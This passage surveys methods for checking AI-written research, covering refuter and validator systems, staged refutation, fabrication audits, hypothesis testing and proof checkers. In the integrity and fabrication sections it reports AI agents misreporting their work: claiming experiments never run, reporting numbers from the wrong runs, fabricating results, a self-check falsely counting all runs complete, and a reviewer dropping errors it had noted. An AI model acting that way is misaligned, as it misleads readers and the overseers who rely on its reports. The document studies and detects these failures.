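The validator also improved other review methods. Nie and colleagues used it to check objections from a debate among several agents and a system that examines a proof in self-contained blocks. With the same 5% limit, the catch rate on Hard2Verify rose from 78.8% to 84.6% for the debate and from 89.6% to 94.4% for the block-based system. So a team that already has a refuter could gain by adding a separate validator to check its objections.

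The sets behind these results contain only 35 to 50 valid solutions each, so a 5% limit allows the loss of just one or two, and the true loss rate could easily be higher. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used for the results. When they instead set the threshold on 100 other valid Putnam solutions, OSVerify still caught 45 of the 58 invalid solutions in Putnam100 and lost 2 of the 50 valid ones. They did not report this check for the other two sets.

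Finally, all the valid solutions in Putnam100 are official ones, while AI models wrote all the invalid ones. A validator could tell them apart by style, especially after training on other Putnam solutions. FirstProof-Eval mixes human and AI solutions, and training helped much less there. The 62.3% is therefore a better guide to research papers than the 89.6%, and at that rate people would still have to find more than a third of the invalid solutions.

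### What experts save

The reason to accept some lost results is that experts have limited time. Let *p* be the share of candidate solutions that are valid. For each valid solution that gets past the filter, experts have to review

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *f*))

candidates on average. The 1 is the valid solution itself, and the fraction is the number of invalid ones that come with it.

Suppose 5% of 1,000 candidate solutions are valid and the filter wrongly rejects 5% of those. Experts then receive 47.5 valid solutions on average. If the filter catches 38.4% of the 950 invalid candidates, about 585 get through, and experts review 13.3 candidates for each valid one. If it catches 70.4%, about 281 get through, and experts review 6.9 for each valid one. The total falls from about 633 reviews to 329, and the filter rejects two or three valid solutions in either case.

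The savings depend heavily on how rare valid results are. The next table is based on the Putnam100 catch rates and the same assumption that each filter loses 5% of the valid solutions.

| Share of candidates that are valid | No filter | Whole-solution verdicts | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 20 | 13.3 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 100 | 65 | 32 | 12 |

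When half the candidates are valid, a better filter saves an expert very little time, which may not justify losing one valid result in 20. When 1% are valid, OSVerify halves the expert's workload, which would otherwise be 65 reviews per result. The formula counts only reviews, so it ignores the harm of losing a valid result, whether that result is a major discovery or a trivial lemma. Whoever sets the limit on *f* has to take that harm into account.

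### Errors in eleven preprints

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify, this time with leading commercial models, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in an area of mathematics. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal models had missed. The papers' main conclusions still held after revision.

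Not all 11 results failed, though a summary that mentioned only the mistakes would suggest they had. We can learn little about false alarms from this finding, because Nie and colleagues count the confirmed mistakes but not the accusations that experts dismissed.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes cases in which ordinary AI reviews had already missed errors. In one, twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong with an early draft of a number-theory proof. OSVerify, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error that affected three places. In another case, OSVerify found a major error in a manuscript that Codex had reviewed. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews raised no objection, but OSVerify then found a second error that broke the repaired proof.

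These cases suggest that the method can matter more than the model. However, Liu is a co-author of both OSVerify and the number-theory proof, and chose which cases to present. A run of OSVerify typically takes one to five hours, so OSVerify may have searched for longer than the earlier reviews did. A fair test would give an ordinary reviewer the same time and report the results for every paper, including those in which OSVerify found nothing or reported an error that wasn't there.

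### Refutation in stages

OSVerify's proposer and validator work on a finished solution. A refuter can also examine findings before anyone publishes them. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, used this approach over 31 days to look for flaws in software and technical standards. AI agents generated about 171 candidate findings, which then had to survive up to four stages:

1. One agent argues that the finding is real, and two others try to refute it. The refuters see the claim but not the first agent's reasoning.
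2. Two agents argue for the finding and three against it, with different amounts of background information.
3. A practical test has to confirm the finding where possible, and further agents challenge its severity.
4. A model from another family criticises the finding after reading only a short summary.

A finding passes the first stage only if neither refuter produces a well-grounded objection and the advocate makes a plausible case. Requiring refuters to ground their objections and the advocate to argue for the finding is a safeguard against a refuter that objects to everything. A human operator can overrule the agents.

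The process discarded about 135 of the 171 candidates, or 79%. In two later projects that used the finished procedure from the start, it discarded 25 of 30. Outside maintainers and standards committees have accepted many of the surviving findings, while others are still under review.

A high discard rate could mean that most candidates were bad, that the refuters were too strict, or both. Agarwal did not measure recall, so nobody knows how many of the 135 discarded candidates were real. If 5% were, the process lost about seven real findings and kept at most 36, for a recall of at most 84%.

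It is also unclear how much each stage contributed. Agarwal estimates that the first stage removed 63% of the candidates and the second 42% of the rest. Together these would account for about 134 of the 135 discarded candidates, but Agarwal also credits about five to the model from another family. The shares are rough because they combine several waves of candidates and one person assigned the rejections to stages afterwards. Agarwal didn't test what each stage adds by running the process without it.

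The procedure also gained new rules after each failure, and the same person ran every project. Later successes may partly reflect that person's growing experience or the choice of project. Part of the case for not showing refuters the earlier reasoning is also weaker now. Agarwal cites Song's result that a review in a new session beats one in the same conversation, which appears to be the comparison that Song later withdrew.

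The model from another family was more useful for checking corrections. In one project, it found errors in 3 of 19 corrections that models from the first family had approved. An author agent can therefore accept a valid complaint and still damage a paper by adopting the proposed correction without checking it.

### Unanimous and wrong

In an early project, ten agents assigned to examine an alleged flaw all confirmed it, including one running on a more capable model. An agent in a new session then ran a test that showed the flaw did not exist. The ten reviewers had all relied on the same false assumption. Agarwal writes in the introduction and conclusion that more than 80 agents endorsed the flaw, but in the detailed account, 80 is the number of agents in the whole project, and ten confirmed the flaw.

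According to Agarwal, some agents in that project were told to attack the finding, but this did not prevent the mistake. A refuter that shares the author's false assumption may test other parts of the claim but will not test that assumption. The earlier results on correlated judges explain why adding more such refuters helps little. In another project, three agents misread a technical text in the same way, and a fourth, which started without their conclusions, caught the mistake.

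Unanimous rejection can also be wrong. In one case, all the refuters rejected a candidate finding because they thought the conditions needed to trigger the flaw would never occur in practice. The operator overruled them, and another agent, assigned to search for easier conditions, found some that were far more plausible. The flaw turned out to be real and was later listed in a public register.

The refuters had good reason to reject the version of the claim they saw, but they mistakenly treated one failed argument for the finding as a refutation of the finding itself. Reviewers of a research paper can make the same mistake. For example, a counterexample to a lemma shows that the proof relying on it fails, but the theorem may still be true. A refuter should therefore report whether it has refuted the conclusion or only the argument for it.

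Agarwal concludes that unanimity should not raise confidence by itself. The cases are too few to support a general rule, and they were noticed because the agents were wrong. Agents may be unanimous and right far more often, but nobody counted how often. Still, the cases show that a chain shouldn't treat a unanimous verdict as final, whether it accepts or rejects a finding. Agarwal suggests giving unanimously rejected findings to a new agent with instructions to confirm them, but has not tested this.

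### Lower severity after a challenge

Severity ratings changed more predictably than verdicts. When agents challenged the severity ratings of nine findings, eight of the ratings fell. Agarwal interprets this as a correction of inflated claims, which is plausible because the agents that proposed the findings had to argue that the findings mattered.

An agent told to challenge a high rating may also lower it whether or not it is too high. Nine cases with no independent rating aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The GPT-5 checker in *To Err Is Human*, which was not told to challenge a high rating, understated severity more often than it overstated it. Whether an agent rates severity too high or too low may therefore depend on its task as much as on the model.

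OSVerify's validator offers a way to limit both errors because it has to base the severity label on the mistake's consequence. A mistake is minor if the solution already contains a complete valid route without it, and substantial if the only route depends on it. If this test were applied to a paper, "critical" would describe the mistake's effect on the paper rather than how strongly the refuter objects.

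### What survival proves

Koren's account of using AI for economic theory shows why a paper isn't verified just because no accusation against it holds up. Koren asked models to design incentives that would stop students and instructors from manipulating grades. In one of three methods, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 proposed results, Codex running GPT-5.5 tried to refute them, and Koren decided which objections were valid. Computer simulations checked some of the claims.

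The process overturned three of its own claims. The first was that an adjusted grade would always remove the incentive to choose easy courses. Codex found a small counterexample, and the claim held only on average. The second was that payments to instructors could balance out without a subsidy, but the process proved this impossible under the conditions Koren had set. The third was that the adjustment had to leave out a student's own grades to remove the incentive on average, but the standard version already removed it without leaving them out.

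Koren notes that an author can easily miss such errors even when rereading carefully. In another method, Claude wrote a complete proof alone, with no refuter and no simulations, and the result was the most polished and least tested of the three documents.

Codex also raised many false alarms, flagging standard conventions as errors and calling for more generality than the results needed. Koren treats each objection as "a lead, not a verdict" and checks the algebra before accepting or dismissing it. A genuine catch usually comes with a concrete counterexample or points to a step that doesn't follow. Koren reports no rate for either kind of objection, and the account covers only one problem and one operator. Koren also states at the start that the mathematics in the draft is unverified.

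A claim that Codex failed to break has survived only the attacks Codex tried. If the proposer and refuter both accept the same flawed lemma, neither will question it. A simulation can also miss the problem, and Koren's ran from a single random starting point. Koren recommends four checks for any claim that other results depend on: a proof that marks its own gaps, an attack by a separate model, a numerical test where one is possible, and a reviewer with the power to reject. That reviewer rejected part of the work in the third method, a scheme meant to reward honest grading under which an instructor who always reported the same value would have scored better than an honest one.

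How far to trust a candidate that passes OSVerify depends on the base rate, the share of candidates that were valid before screening. If experts have to review 6.9 passing candidates for each valid one, a passing candidate has about a 14% chance of being valid. If half the candidates were valid before screening, the chance would be 76%.

The weight of a failed refutation also depends on what the refuter tried. Koren's protocol keeps the refuter's instructions, its full response and the reasons for dismissing any objection, and it records "the verifier found nothing" as evidence. A later reader can then see whether the refuter attacked the step in question or spent its effort elsewhere. Koren's published list of errors can't include any that got past the models, the simulations and Koren's own reading.

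## Which claims can be settled by evidence instead of another opinion?

When a reviewer doubts a number in a paper, the experiment's log is a better authority than a second opinion, because it either contains the result or it doesn't. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) sets out the evidence that four common kinds of claim need. A cited work has to exist and match the paper's description of it. A number has to be traceable to a recorded output, and a description of a method to the code. A conclusion such as "5% better than the baseline" has to follow from numbers and methods that are themselves backed by evidence. The table adds proofs, general claims about the world and judgments of importance.

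| Claim | What can settle it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A number from an experiment | The log of the run that produced it | Whether the experiment was sound |
| A citation | The cited source | Whether the source is right |
| A description of a method | The code | Whether the method suits the problem |
| A proof | A proof assistant | Whether the formal statement matches the paper's |
| A general claim about the world | A new test | How far it holds beyond the test |
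| A judgment of importance | None of these | The judgment itself |

Ding and colleagues rank evidence in a similar order, with formal proof at the top, executable tests and physical experiments below it, and a model's opinion near the bottom.

### An integrity check that 114 of 135 papers failed

*Into the Unknown* shows how AI-written papers fare when a judge compares them with the underlying files. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine AI agents attempted each follow-up. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a detailed specification, and had no time limit. The agent then submitted a new paper with its code and logs.

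GPT-6 Astra graded every submission four times. It checked whether the paper was honest about the work, whether the required files were complete, and whether the results met conditions the scientist had set in advance. No submission met all three requirements. Only 21 passed the honesty check: 11 by GPT-6 Astra itself, 6 by GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 by Claude Opus 5.5. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the paper claimed work the agent had not done. Many had more than one of these problems. Only two presented hard-coded values as computed results.

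A submission fails the check if it misses a single criterion. If meeting 90% of the criteria were enough, 31 submissions would pass instead of 21, but none from the other six agents would.

The agents had also checked their own work. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments at two sizes, but its launch script covered some of them at only one size. It then wrote a program to confirm that all the runs had finished, using the launch script as its list of runs. The program reported 41 out of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never started. Only a comparison with the original plan could have shown that they were missing.

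### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A failed integrity check doesn't show whether an agent invented a number or copied the wrong one. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark's published files to find out. Two members of the team labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 158 came from the result the submitted paper described, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 had no source in the files. After correcting for how they drew the sample, the team estimates that about four in five unsupported numbers exist somewhere in the files.

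One paper gave 0.045 as a method's error, but the matching value in the files was the standard deviation of a different run. Another credited its proposed method with the baseline's fidelity of 0.9992. A third reported an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, but the only match was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

The last example may be a coincidence, because the files contain so many numbers that an invented value will often match one of them. When the team slightly altered the reported numbers so that they were certainly wrong, 88% still matched something. The headline figure alone therefore can't show that agents mixed up real results. The pattern of the errors is better evidence, such as a single run's result presented as an average. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that only a few of the matches were with unrelated lines. The official judge's explanations also tend to describe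 small departures from real work. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs show 320, and another claimed ten repetitions where the agent had run nine.

A real number from the wrong run can mislead readers as much as an invented one. Meng and colleagues found a paper by the second version of the AI Scientist that reported a score of 25.39, although the submitted code scored 22.79. The higher score came from a variant that the system had tested but not chosen. The model writing the paper had received summaries of every stage and took the wrong number. The same kind of mix-up explained four of that system's seven failed score checks, and in one of the four, the paper reported a worse score than the submitted code had achieved.

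### Matching the context as well as the value

The obvious automatic check is to search the agent's files for the reported number. In the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled, this search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported claims. They therefore built a checker that uses fixed rules and no language model, and that also tests whether the words around the number fit.

The checker first finds every result that rounds to the reported number, ignoring large data dumps. It then compares the words around the number in the paper, *C*, with the words that label the result in the file, *E*:

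score = |*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| · |*C*|).

The numerator counts shared words, and the denominator lowers the score of long, generic labels that overlap with almost everything. The best match must score at least 0.12, a threshold the team fixed before labelling any claims.

Finally, the checker repeats the search with up to ten false values close to the real one. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If any of them scores as high as the reported number, the context isn't enough to identify the result, so the checker doesn't certify the claim.

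One paper reports that an entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. The files contain 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scores 0.38, higher than the score of any false value, so the checker certifies the claim. Another paper reports 0.1000 as an encoder's result. That value occurs 24 times in the files, but the best match is a configuration setting that scores 0.11, so the checker leaves the claim uncertified. The human labels agree with both decisions.

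The team also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the evidence that the annotators had seen and asked it to label each claim.

| Method | Traceable claims accepted, of 158 | Unsupported claims accepted, of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 158 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 150 | 19 |
| Fixed-rule checker | 78 | 7 |

The checker was right about 78 of the 85 claims it certified (92%), but it certifies only about 23% of all claims. Claude Opus 5.5 recognises nearly all the traceable claims but also accepts 36% of the unsupported ones. The two methods work well together. Among 129 claims not used for tuning, both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. However, the methods are not fully independent, because Claude Opus 5.5 saw only the candidate results the checker had retrieved.

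### "Not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker left 126 of the 211 labelled claims uncertified, and 80 of those were traceable. A meta-reviewer who read "not certified" as "wrong" would make 80 false accusations to catch 46 unsupported claims, a precision of 37%. The checker sometimes failed because a sentence contained several numbers, which diluted the match, and sometimes because a line with a vague label outranked the right one. These failures have little to do with honesty, and the same is true of Claude Code's failure to recognise gpt-5. Hu found that a later summary can even drop the word "unverified".

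A checker can reduce this risk by giving unverifiable claims their own category. *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues) does this with a coding agent that extracts each numerical result and figure from a paper, compares it with the code and logs, and runs the code if it needs more evidence. The agent labels a claim a fabrication if the data, experiment or result differs from what the paper describes, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. If the code is missing or inconclusive, it labels the claim "unverifiable".

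Across 144 AI-written papers, the agent verified 50% of 6,978 claims, called 28.8% unverifiable and called 21.2% fabrications. The distinction between unverifiable and fabricated claims matters most for the 27 accepted Agents4Science papers in the study. The agent called about 12% of their claims fabrications and another 68.5% unverifiable. Combining the two categories would give a fabrication rate of about 80%.

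Six AI researchers reviewed 144 suspected fabrications from 30 papers and confirmed 142. One fabrication, in submission 220 to Agents4Science, was a success rate of 85.5%. The paper reported it as a measurement of how often a task succeeded, but the code produced it by adding random noise to a fixed 0.85. AI reviewers missed more than 85% of the fabrications that FabScore found in Agents4Science papers, mainly because they worked from the text and not the code.

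The team did not measure how many fabrications FabScore misses, but it did compare two coding agents on the same 30 papers. Claude Code flagged 144 claims and OpenAI's Codex flagged 337, and people confirmed 270 of Codex's flags. If the two agents divided the papers into similar claims, Claude Code missed at least 128 of those 270. The team chose Claude Code for its precision and used it for the main results, so the real fabrication rate may be well above the reported 21.2%.

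Fabrication rates vary widely between systems. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases, often after an experiment had failed to run. That figure is rough because it comes from testing Claude Code on only ten hand-picked tasks, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model. In the FabScore study, only 0.4% of the claims by FARS, a research system from 2026, were fabrications, though 10% of its papers contained at least one.

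### Two judges with the same files

Even with the files available, a model can misjudge whether they support the paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions from *Into the Unknown* with the benchmark's instructions and criteria. It passed 12 on integrity, twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had. Chance may explain part of the gap, since Claude Opus 5.5 graded 26 of the 30 only once. In the benchmark's own test of consistency, it gave the same integrity verdict in all four runs for only 69% of submissions.

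Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference between companies was not statistically significant. GPT-6 Astra gave more passes to its own papers than to any other agent's. This may not be favouritism, because both judges and the fixed-rule checker, which has no model to favour, found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents. The checker certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, of which there were only four, and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 8% to 17% for the other seven agents.

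The checker certified only 14% of the numbers in Claude Opus 5.5's papers, but the official judge, GPT-6 Astra, rated the papers' integrity almost as highly as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Only two or three of the official criteria for each paper cover whether numbers can be traced, so the judge may have looked at little beyond the headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they didn't label enough of Claude Opus 5.5's claims to test it.

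### Links from a sentence to its evidence

The fixed-rule checker has to link each sentence to the result it refers to. ScientistOne, the research system that Meng and colleagues built, records these links as it writes. It first drafts a summary and tags every factual claim with its evidence, which can be a log line, a score, a cited work or an experiment. A program checks that the evidence exists and that the scores match, and a model looks for contradictions and overstatements. The system then writes the paper from the corrected summary and checks each claim against its evidence again, since rephrasing can change a claim's meaning.

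In 15 papers by ScientistOne, 627 of 639 numbers matched the log line cited for them. Most of the 12 failures were extraction errors, such as reading the 80 in "80GB GPU" as a result. But the check allows a 5% difference, and it compares each number with whatever line the writer chose. If the writer linked a claim about its own method to the baseline's result, the numbers would still match. So the 98% match rate doesn't rule out the kind of error that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found.

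Rerunning the code is a stronger test. The team audited 75 papers, 15 from each of five systems, and reran the submitted code for 12 papers per system. The rerun matched the main score for all 12 of ScientistOne's papers, compared with between 5 and 11 for the other systems. A mismatch didn't always mean that the paper was wrong. Some of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed because helper files were missing, and random variation caused other mismatches. A paper could also report the right score but misinterpret it. One by DeepScientist correctly gave a cost of 1035.1 but said that higher was better, which made the worst result look like the best.

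The team also searched scholarly databases for every reference. All 337 of ScientistOne's references matched real publications, while up to 21% of another system's did not. Three of the flagged references came from a single entry that listed a real 2013 paper under the invented title "SGD with Momentum". A reader could probably still find that paper, unlike a study that never existed. Finding a source doesn't show that it supports the sentence citing it. To check that, ScientistOne has a model compare the claim with the source's abstract, which again relies on an opinion.

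One ScientistOne paper described an "LLM-guided evolutionary search", but its code was a fixed routing rule that never called a language model. Vague praise such as "near-optimal" also went undetected in some papers because it contains no number to compare with a log. The comparison with other systems somewhat favours ScientistOne because the same team designed both the system and the audit.

### Testing a claim about the world

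A log can show that an experiment produced a number, but testing a general claim, such as that a gene regulates a protein, takes a new experiment. One test can outweigh many opinions. In Agarwal's project, a single run overturned a panel's unanimous judgment. But an AI system that keeps testing until something works will eventually find apparent support for almost any claim.

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that limits this risk. POPPER tries to refute the *null hypothesis*, which is that the effect doesn't exist. One agent proposes a prediction that should hold if the null hypothesis is true, for example that the activity of the gene is unrelated to that of the protein's other genes. A second model checks that the prediction follows from the null hypothesis, and another agent tests the prediction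 on existing data.

Each test gives a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the prediction is true. POPPER converts it into an *e-value*,

*e* = *κ* · *p*^(*κ* − 1), with *κ* between 0 and 1,

and multiplies the e-values from successive tests. It declares the hypothesis supported once the product reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the acceptable risk of supporting a false hypothesis. For a risk of 10%, the product has to reach 10.

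The rule works like a series of fair bets. If the null hypothesis is true, each e-value averages at most 1, so the product does not tend to grow. A gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten dollars. This holds no matter how the gambler chooses each bet or when they stop. POPPER can therefore look at earlier results, choose another test and stop as soon as the product is high enough.

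Huang and colleagues give the example of whether the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a protein immune cells use as a signal. Their first two products match *κ* = 0.5, which gives *e* = 0.5/√*p*.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interactions between the proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlated gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
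| Variants that affect the gene's activity | none | none | 2.67 |
| Rare variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 61.5 |

The first test found nothing and halved the product. The third gave no p-value. Leaving it out, the product after the fourth test is about 61.5, well above the threshold of 10, so POPPER declares the hypothesis supported. Huang and colleagues list a final product of 30.78, about half as much, as if the third test had also counted as 0.5. Both numbers are above 10, so the conclusion is the same.

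To measure how often POPPER supports false hypotheses, the team shuffled the data so that no real effects remained. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, POPPER supported between 8.2% and 10.3% of the hypotheses, close to the intended limit of 10%. Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, supported between 17% and 31%. On the original data, POPPER supported 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses, so a hypothesis it doesn't support is unconfirmed rather than refuted.

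The mathematical guarantee holds only if the tests are valid and the predictions follow from the null hypothesis. Without the model that checks relevance, POPPER supported 34% of the false hypotheses in one dataset. It supported 78% when the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku ran the system. The relevance check is itself a model's opinion, and it rated 85% of proposed tests as strongly relevant, while human raters passed 77%.

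The 10% limit also applies to each hypothesis separately. Suppose POPPER tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and marks as supported 60% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. Of the 150 hypotheses marked as supported, 90 (60%) are false. Huang and colleagues leave controlling that share to future work.

### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematical proofs can be tested more strictly with a *proof assistant*, a program such as Lean, Coq or Isabelle that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms by fixed logical rules. Ding and colleagues call such programs sound, meaning that they don't accept invalid proofs, and deterministic, meaning that they always give the same answer for the same proof. Once Lean has accepted a complete proof, asking five more models whether its steps are valid provides almost no further evidence.

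Lean checks a formal statement, but a paper states its theorem in ordinary language. A person or a model has to translate one into the other, and Lean can't check whether the translation is faithful. For instance, when Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0, so a formula copied symbol for symbol from a paper may mean something different. The formal version may also include an extra assumption that makes the theorem weaker. If its assumptions contradict each other, the theorem is true but applies to nothing. Proof assistants also let users add their own axioms, and a proof that relies on an added axiom can be trusted only if the axiom can.

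Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. This is much less work than reviewing the proof, because a mathematician can compare a few lines and the definitions behind them instead of following fifty pages of argument. Testing simple cases helps. For the claim that every tree has at least two leaves, trying a tree with a single point would show whether the formal statement includes the missing condition that the tree has more than one point.

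### Judgments that no record can settle

No log or proof can show that a result is important. *Into the Unknown* tested how far its AI judge could match scientists on such questions. The scientists each read three AI-written follow-ups to their own papers without knowing which agent had produced them. The judge agreed with all 41 of their points about whether a follow-up had achieved its goal. Among the points that the criteria covered, it agreed with about 80% of those about major weaknesses and 69% of those about scientific quality and impact, averaged over the papers. The comparison starts from the scientists' criticisms, so it doesn't show how often the judge criticised something they considered sound.

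One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The judge had marked the same point as satisfied, listing the paper's comparisons with other methods. Both were right that the comparisons existed, but the two disagreed about whether they explained the design.

Before any agent started, the scientists wrote down what a successful follow-up would have to achieve, which made part of the judgment easier to check. Reviewers can use the files to check whether a new method reaches the old one's accuracy with half the data, but whether anyone needed a more efficient method is still a matter of opinion.

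## How should a verification chain be built so that errors do not stack up?

A verification chain can limit compounding by using the most reliable evidence first and changing the paper last. Suppose an AI-written paper on image recognition contains the sentence "Our filter lowers the average error from 12.4% to 9.8% over five runs." This example is invented, but most of the steps below come from systems that researchers have built.

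| Stage | What the checker sees | What it may output | What it may not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the claims | The whole paper | Each claim in the paper's own words, and expected statements that are missing | The wording |
| 2. Check the evidence | One claim, with the code, logs and cited sources | Supported, refuted or unresolved, with a link to the evidence | The experiment, its data or its metric |
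| 3. Propose errors | The paper and its files, but not the author agent's conversation | Suspected errors with evidence, or an empty list | The status of any claim |
| 4. Validate | One suspected error, with the paper and files | Not real, minor, substantial or unresolved | The wording of the accusation |
| 5. Decide | The full record of a disputed or important claim | A decision and the reason for it | Earlier entries in the record |
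| 6. Revise | Confirmed errors and the claims that depend on them | New wording or a new experiment | Claims without a confirmed error |

### One claim, six stages

The first stage splits the sentence into three claims: the baseline's average error is 12.4%, the error with the filter is 9.8%, and the filter causes the difference. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a review system that splits sentences this way when the parts need different evidence. The system also confirms that each quoted passage appears in the paper.

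A list of claims can't include what the authors left out. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The seven errors that no AI system caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that the authors reported all their measures and exclusions. The first stage therefore also needs a checklist of what this kind of paper should report, such as the number of discarded runs.

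At the second stage, a program finds the ten runs in the logs and recalculates both averages. This supports the two numbers, but the causal claim stays unresolved because no log can show that the comparison was fair.

A checker that reruns code needs strict limits, because an agent with too much freedom could change an experiment until it agreed with the paper. FactReview accepts a run as evidence only if the dataset, metric and model match the claim. Its agent may repair file paths and software versions up to three times, but it may not change the model, data or evaluation. In a test with 56 planned runs, these repairs raised the number of usable results from 24 to 36.

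At the third stage, a model in a new session looks for errors and proposes two. It finds in the configuration files that the version with the filter trained for 80 passes over the data and the baseline for only 50. It also writes, from memory, that the dataset does not exist.

A separate validator receives one accusation at a time. For the first, it opens both configuration files, confirms the training lengths, and labels the error substantial because the paper has no other evidence that the filter helps. For the second, it finds the dataset on the publisher's site and labels the accusation not real.

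The comparison was unfair because the training was unequal, but the filter may still work, so the causal claim remains unresolved. The paper's conclusion depends on that claim, so it goes to a person, who orders five new baseline runs with 80 passes each. Their average error is 10.6%, and all five are clearly worse than the runs with the filter.

The author agent revises the sentence only at this point, to read "With equal training, the filter lowers the average error from 10.6% to 9.8%." The abstract also says that the filter "cuts errors by a fifth". That claim depends on the old baseline, so the chain reopens it, and the new figure is about 8%. Both revised sentences go back to the second stage because corrections can contain errors. The chain does not reopen the rest of the paper.

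### The claim record

Every stage reads and extends the same record. After the rerun, the entry for the causal claim might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | "Our filter lowers the average error from 12.4% to 9.8% over five runs" |
| Evidence for | Logs of the ten original runs |
| Evidence against | Configuration files showing 80 and 50 passes; logs of five new baseline runs |
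| Status | Refuted as worded; replaced by a claim with the new baseline |
| Who checked it, and how | A script recalculated the averages; one model compared the configurations; another opened both files; a person ordered and read the new runs |
| Claims that depend on it | "cuts errors by a fifth", in the abstract |

The author agent should not control this record. Xia and Wang (2026), in *ResearchLoop*, note that an agent that keeps the record in its own conversation can rewrite it or lose it when the conversation ends. In their system, agents can add evidence but can't approve their own claims, and rejected claims stay on file. They compared the system with an ordinary research prompt on 16 tasks, running each task three times. The share of unsupported claims was about 13% with the ordinary prompt and 5% with their system. However, the audit script counted a claim as supported if it was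 linked to evidence, regardless of the evidence's quality. The difference across the 16 tasks was also just short of statistical significance.

There is better evidence for having a program rather than a model set each claim's final status. In FactReview, a model judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient, and a program then sets the status by fixed rules. When Yue and colleagues had the model apply the same rules to the same judgements instead, the share of problematic claims labelled as supported rose from 6.8% to 12.4%.

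Reviewers' findings enter the shared record as claims and need the same evidence as the author's. Claude Code's accusation that gpt-5 did not exist would have been marked unresolved until someone found a source, and later stages would have seen that mark. A shared record also keeps true findings from being lost. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports that its AI reviewer noted some planted errors in its working log but left them out of the final review.

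Reopening only the claims affected by a revision avoids exposing the rest of the paper to error again, but it works only if the record lists the dependencies correctly. If nobody had linked "a fifth" in the abstract to the old baseline, the abstract would still be wrong.

### Where people should spend their time

People can check only some of the claims. Let *e* be the share of claims that are wrong, *b* the share that people check, and *R* the share of all errors that fall among the checked claims. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, show that the error rate among the unchecked claims is

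*e*(1 − *R*) / (1 − *b*).

Suppose 10 of 200 claims are wrong and a person has time to check 20. A random sample of 20 will contain one error on average, which leaves 9 errors in the other 180 claims, still 5%. If the 20 are instead targeted and include five of the errors, the error rate among the rest falls to 2.8%. Targeted checks are therefore much better at reducing the error rate than random checks, which are useful for measuring it.

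A model's stated confidence is a mediocre guide to which claims to check. Gulati and Wunder compared stated confidence with a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity. On mathematics problems, when 5% of answers went to review, the classifier caught 1 to 23 percentage points more of the errors than stated confidence did. The classifier did worse when they moved it to a different set of problems, and it requires access to the model's internals.

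*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) tested another way to choose which cases people review, based on calibrated evidence about each case. Clinicians reviewed a model's classifications of patients' treatments in rounds of five patients. The error rate among the remaining patients fell to 5% after an average of 8.9 rounds with this method, 12.2 when the model's confidence guided the choice, and 16.3 with random selection.

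Sending every doubtful claim to a person would produce a long queue. In *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026), an AI agent compared 2,335 claims from fact-checking collections with evidence and decided which needed an author's attention. It flagged 1,270 of the 1,435 problematic claims and 295 of the 900 supported ones. At the same rates, a paper with 100 claims, 20 of them problematic, would produce a queue of about 44 claims, of which only about 18 would be problematic.

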